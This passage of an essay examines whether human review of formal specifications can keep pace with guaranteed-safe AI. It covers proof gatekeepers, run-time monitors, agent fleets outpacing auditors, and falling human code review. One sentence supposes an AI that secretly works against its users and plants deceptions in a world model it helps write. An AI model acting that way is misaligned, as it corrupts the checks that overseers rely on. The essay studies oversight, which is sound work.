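5. If reviewers miss a fault, no later check is as reliable as a proof.

If all five are true, wide use of guaranteed-safe AI will lead either to guarantees that nobody has properly reviewed or to a long queue for a few experts. This worry is older than language models. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) has the subtitle "Specification is the New Bottleneck".

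### Does a proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues for the first premise in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. But he argues that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince him that the model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

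For the village, the list might include "the battery is weaker than its data sheet says" and "every car arrives at once". A grid engineer could read the whole list in an evening without knowing any formal notation. But the list doesn't show whether the controller can handle both at once on a cloudy day, whereas a proof can cover every such combination. The proof therefore leaves reviewers with a smaller problem, since they no longer have to understand the neural network. Engineers also need the list to write the world model, so threat modelling is more a first step than an alternative.

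Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can reason formally about a model with billions of parameters. Ammann largely agrees in her reply to critics, but says that the approach doesn't depend on such reasoning. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes the alternative, in which the large model submits a solution with a proof and a gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid.

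The other objection is to a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark for DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds thought they wanted a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that they meant a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. This is a good answer, but it also supports the first premise, because the guarantee then depends on how good the board's list is.

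Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure that property by any method. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims certainty for a rival approach. Hatfield-Dodds does not, and like Dalrymple and colleagues he wants a portfolio of methods. He is asking how experts should spend their time, because two methods can rest on equally doubtful assumptions while one takes far more hours to review.

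The first premise is true of the guarantee, but a village can be safer than its guarantee implies, because a fuse still protects the cable if the world model is wrong. Another commenter on Ammann's post supported run-time monitoring but argued that nobody who trusted the guarantee would see a need for it. However, the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition, so people who take the guarantee seriously have more reason to want a monitor.

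### What only people can decide

Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. One objection is that users and experts are poor judges. The Python programmers missed half of the faulty assertions, and Lahiri himself says that automated measures can now evaluate specifications at least as well as experts. A language model might also predict what residents want more accurately than an engineer who has never met them.

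The premise covers less than it seems to. A meter can show whether the battery delivers 200 kilowatts, and a solver can find an evening on which a limit on the average load and a limit on the peak load give different results. People then only have to say which result they want.

Handing that decision to an AI system would put the system in the trusted base. Ammann doesn't want to automate world modelling completely, because the model would then contain the AI's mistakes, or its deceptions if the AI were secretly working against its users. In her programme thesis, she lists how much AI can help as an open question, since the answer depends on how reliable it is and how well its aims match people's. If the village trusted an AI system to approve specifications alone, it would have less reason to demand a proof before letting the same system run the grid.

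An AI system that only searches for counterexamples needs much less trust, because a person can check each one it finds. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. People have to make the decisions, but machines can do much of the searching. This matters for the next premise, because the work that grows with the length of a specification is mainly searching.

### How the work grows with length

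Suppose, for illustration, that the village's specification has 200 clauses, and that any two might conflict or leave a gap between them. A specification with n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so this one has 19,900. If each pair took five minutes to check, one reviewer would need about 1,660 hours, roughly a working year. Doubling the specification to 400 clauses would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, to 79,800. Some faults appear only when three clauses combine, and 200 clauses have more than 1.3 million sets of three.

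Engineers can reduce this by dividing the specification into modules. Each module has an interface, which is a short statement of what the module needs from the others and provides to them.

| | One specification of 200 clauses | Ten modules of 20 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clauses to compare | 19,900 | 1,900 |
| Pairs of modules to compare | None | 45 |
| Time at five minutes per pair of clauses and one hour per pair of modules | 1,660 hours | 200 hours |

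The saving is real only if clauses in different modules interact solely through the interfaces. Dividing the text leaves 18,000 pairs of clauses that nobody reads together, and the reviewers assume that none of these pairs matters.

In software, engineers can make this a safe assumption. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes LionsOS, an operating system made of small modules with narrow interfaces. The seL4 kernel enforces the boundaries between them, so one module can't quietly change another's data.

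Nothing in the village enforces boundaries like that. Suppose one team reviews the battery module and another reviews the charger module, and the interface between them is a single number, the power available to the chargers. But both modules also use the same mobile network. If the network fails, the chargers stop receiving commands just as the battery's last reading goes out of date. Each team may have accepted a short loss of signal because it expected the other module to compensate.

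Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that many of the worst recent failures in complex systems came from unexpected interactions between components that were each working correctly. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the 2008 banking collapse. They explain that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly and overlook the people and organisations around it. A reviewer who is given one module and its interface sees even less of the system.

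The best evidence for faster-than-linear growth concerns proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of the seL4 project which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of its statement. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports the same pattern across the largest software verifications in a public archive of proofs. But AI is taking over the writing of proofs, and nobody appears to have measured how the time to *review* a specification grows with its size. Counting pairs of clauses probably exaggerates that growth, because most clauses are unrelated and a program can list those that mention the same quantity. However, the program would miss the battery and charger clauses if neither mentions the phone network.

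A common reply is that specifications are much shorter than the systems they govern. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. For software, Lahiri says that one well-chosen class invariant, a property that a whole module must always preserve, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

The saving varies a lot. In *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), the text written for specification and verification was about as long as the program and its tests together. That count somewhat understates the saving, because it includes helper proofs that a reviewer can skip. The chess comparison overstates it, because somebody has already written down the complete rules of chess, whereas engineers have to discover the village's rules, and the world model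 may well end up longer than the controller's code. Short text isn't always quick to review either, since 90% of programmers misjudged the one-line assertion.

### Whether experts can keep up

Companies that use AI to write ordinary code have already faced a version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

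If those percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, then for every 100 changes at the start there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers read more than before, but the company kept pace mainly by letting changes skip human review.

The number of changes per developer rose to 1.8 times its earlier level, while the number that later had to be undone rose to only 1.4 times, so a smaller proportion of changes had to be undone. This is the best evidence against the fourth premise, because it suggests that people can review a smaller share of the work without disaster. It applies only partly to specifications, because developers can undo a bad change once users complain, but a controller that satisfies a wrong specification may cause no complaint until the winter evening that the specification failed to cover.

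Reviewers may also be paying less attention to what they do read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change. The paper interprets this decline as a sign of reduced attention, though better code could also explain it.

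Some developers don't see this as a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster development and people who want a human accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that people must not review code. That policy makes some sense if people review the specification instead, but their review of the specification becomes more important as they spend less time reviewing code.

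The supply of experts is harder to measure. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs like seL4's. Congdon (2025) repeats the guess in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* compares the field's infrastructure to a "guild craft". None of these sources counts reviewers. A reviewer of the village's specification doesn't have to write proofs but must be able to read the notation and know about electricity grids, and that combination may be even rarer.

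Even in aviation and nuclear power, it is hard to find good figures on how many pages of specification a certifier approves in a week or how many approvals turn out to be wrong. The developers of Tokeneer, a small project to build a system that controls entry to a secure area, recorded spending 233.5 person-hours writing its formal specification and checking it with informal proofs, according to *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020). The paper estimates that translating the specification for an automatic prover and proving 523 facts about it would take an engineer another 40 to 120 hours. These are hours of writing and proving, so they give only a rough idea of how long a careful reading might take.

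Suppose one expert needs a week to carefully review a specification of that size, and 300 experts do nothing else for 42 weeks a year. They could review 12,600 specifications annually. That would be plenty if guaranteed-safe AI stayed in power grids and a few other industries, but far too few if every company wanted a specification for each of its AI agents. The five premises describe how the work grows, but whether experts can keep up also depends on how many specifications people need.

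### Reusing specifications and keeping deployments narrow

Proponents expect this number to stay manageable because people can reuse what they have reviewed. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to verify each new AI system against an existing specification. In the village, a better neural network could replace the old one without anyone reviewing the cable limit again.

Reusing clauses between villages reduces the review work, but by less than the share of clauses reused. Suppose a second village takes 180 of the 200 clauses unchanged and adds 20 of its own. Only 10% of the clauses are new, but reviewers must check each new clause against the 180 old ones and the other new ones. That leaves 3,790 pairs to review, or 19% of the original number. This is still a large saving, and a good interface could increase it.

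The greater danger is that the old clauses depend on conditions that no longer hold. The first Ariane 5 rocket, one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of system failure, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had worked well on the older rocket, but Ariane 5 flew a faster path, which produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. A reviewer who approves a battery model for a mild coastal village should therefore record the temperatures for which the approval holds, and someone has to read that record before the model is reused in a mountain village.

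Systems also change after approval. The seL4 team needed about a person-year to update its proofs after adding one feature to the kernel, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. The paper quotes critics of verification who wrote in 1979 that someone might spend two or three years verifying a program if they could be sure it "would remain stable". AI may make the proofs easier to update, but people still have to review the change. If engineers alter one of 200 clauses, reviewers have to check it again against each of the other 199, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes per pair.

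Reuse has been limited so far. Galois describes verified systems as rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another. Mathlib shows that a community can build a shared library of reviewed definitions, but mathematicians want the same definition of a continuous function everywhere. Safety specifications can be harder to share because local preferences vary. For example, villages differ on whose power to cut first.

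Narrow deployments reduce the work in another way. A controller for one cable needs a much smaller specification than a general assistant, and people have a better chance of agreeing on it. Ammann concedes that each application of guaranteed-safe AI may be narrow, but expects that many of them across many fields could add up to something fairly general. A few narrow systems would be easy to review but would leave most AI outside the guarantee. Extending it to much more of AI through thousands of narrow systems would require somebody to review thousands of specifications. Ammann says that the approach requires producing formal models and specifications substantially faster than people have in the past, and she expects AI to provide most of the increase.

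### A small team and a large fleet

ARIA's answer is to help each reviewer oversee more work. Ammann accepts in her thesis that AI-generated work is outpacing the auditing methods built for human authors. If the programme's research on interaction succeeds, she writes, a small human team will be able to "reliably steer, audit, and trust the work of a much larger agent fleet."

If a fleet writes 2,000 clauses a day and the team can read 100, the team sees 5% of them. If ten of the 2,000 are faulty and the team reads a random selection, it will see one faulty clause every two days on average, and may not recognise the fault. If a tool could rank the clauses well enough to put nine of the ten faulty ones among the 100, the team would be much better off than if it had to read everything. The plan therefore depends on tools that recognise suspicious clauses, but the faults that worry people most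 look ordinary, like the incorrect transformer setting of 1.0 in the western US grid model.

Human review has declined among open-source developers who already run fleets of agents. *Comprehension Audits* found that another person reviewed about 50% of their changes in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written ones, and that this share later fell below 30%. These developers had none of the tools that ARIA is paying for, and most of them probably weren't working on anything as dangerous as a power grid. The figures show what happens when people add agents without better ways to audit them, so they support ARIA's diagnosis more than they count against its remedy.

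In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If only a superintelligent system could solve those, the help would come "too late" to protect anyone from such systems. Ammann replies that an assistant for writing formal models is only a short step from the coding assistants that people already use. Since then, AI has become better at writing formal text, which supports her view. Its progress in judging formal text is less clear, since even the better automatic methods accepted about one wrong specification for every right one.

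One commenter on Ammann's post called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another thought this was unfair because the original paper was less than a year old. In the thesis, Ammann now promises credible demonstrations before the programme ends in 2027. A useful demonstration would show how many hours people spent on review and how many planted faults they caught, as well as whether the proofs succeeded.

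### When reviewers miss a fault

A second example shows why the last premise matters. Suppose a specification has four faulty clauses, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each one, about the rate in the Python experiment. A single reviewer finds all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Three reviewers working independently all miss a given fault one time in eight, so together they find all four with probability (7/8)⁴, or about 59%.

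Assuming independence is generous. The last column of the table shows the result if one of the four faults is like the assertion that 90% of programmers misjudged.

| Reviewers | Chance of finding all four faults | Chance if 90% of people miss one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 59% | 18% |
| 9 | 99% | 61% |

Nine reviewers are likely to catch ordinary faults, but not a problem that they all tend to overlook. A tenth engineer with the same training would add little. A tool that generates counterexamples might add more, as might a nurse, who would be more likely to ask about medical equipment.

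Supporters of review can answer that no safety field has a perfect check for missed faults, and several have excellent records anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers of the most critical computer-controlled systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing can't establish a rate that low, so they also need a nearly complete understanding of the system and its hazards. They set this out in a structured argument called an assurance case, which experts read and challenge. Expert review can therefore support very high levels of safety, at least for systems whose designs people understand and don't change too often. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think people understand AI systems well enough for this. They call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround AI components with simpler guards.

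Established fields also learn from accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineering theory improved. The 1996 blackout led to better tests of power plants. If a faulty specification causes a small failure in one village, engineers can correct the specification everywhere, and the correction is easier to distribute if the specification is shared.

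This reply depends on how bad the first failure is. Bloomfield and Rushby think learning by doing is appropriate where some failures are acceptable, but not where harm could be irreversible or threaten society. Their list of system failures includes the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, a certified aircraft that regulators around the world grounded only after a second crash. Sharing a specification makes the first failure worse, because the same fault can affect a thousand villages on the same cold night.

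For the most dangerous systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest collecting early warnings and near misses so that people can act before anything irreversible happens. In the village, the operator could investigate every evening when the cable came within 20 kilowatts of its limit and the world model hadn't predicted it. This might expose a weak battery months before an overload, but it wouldn't reveal that a short power cut had set off the alarm on a resident's ventilator. No meter records the alarm, so the operator would learn of it only if the resident had somewhere to report it and somebody there understood that the specification might be wrong.
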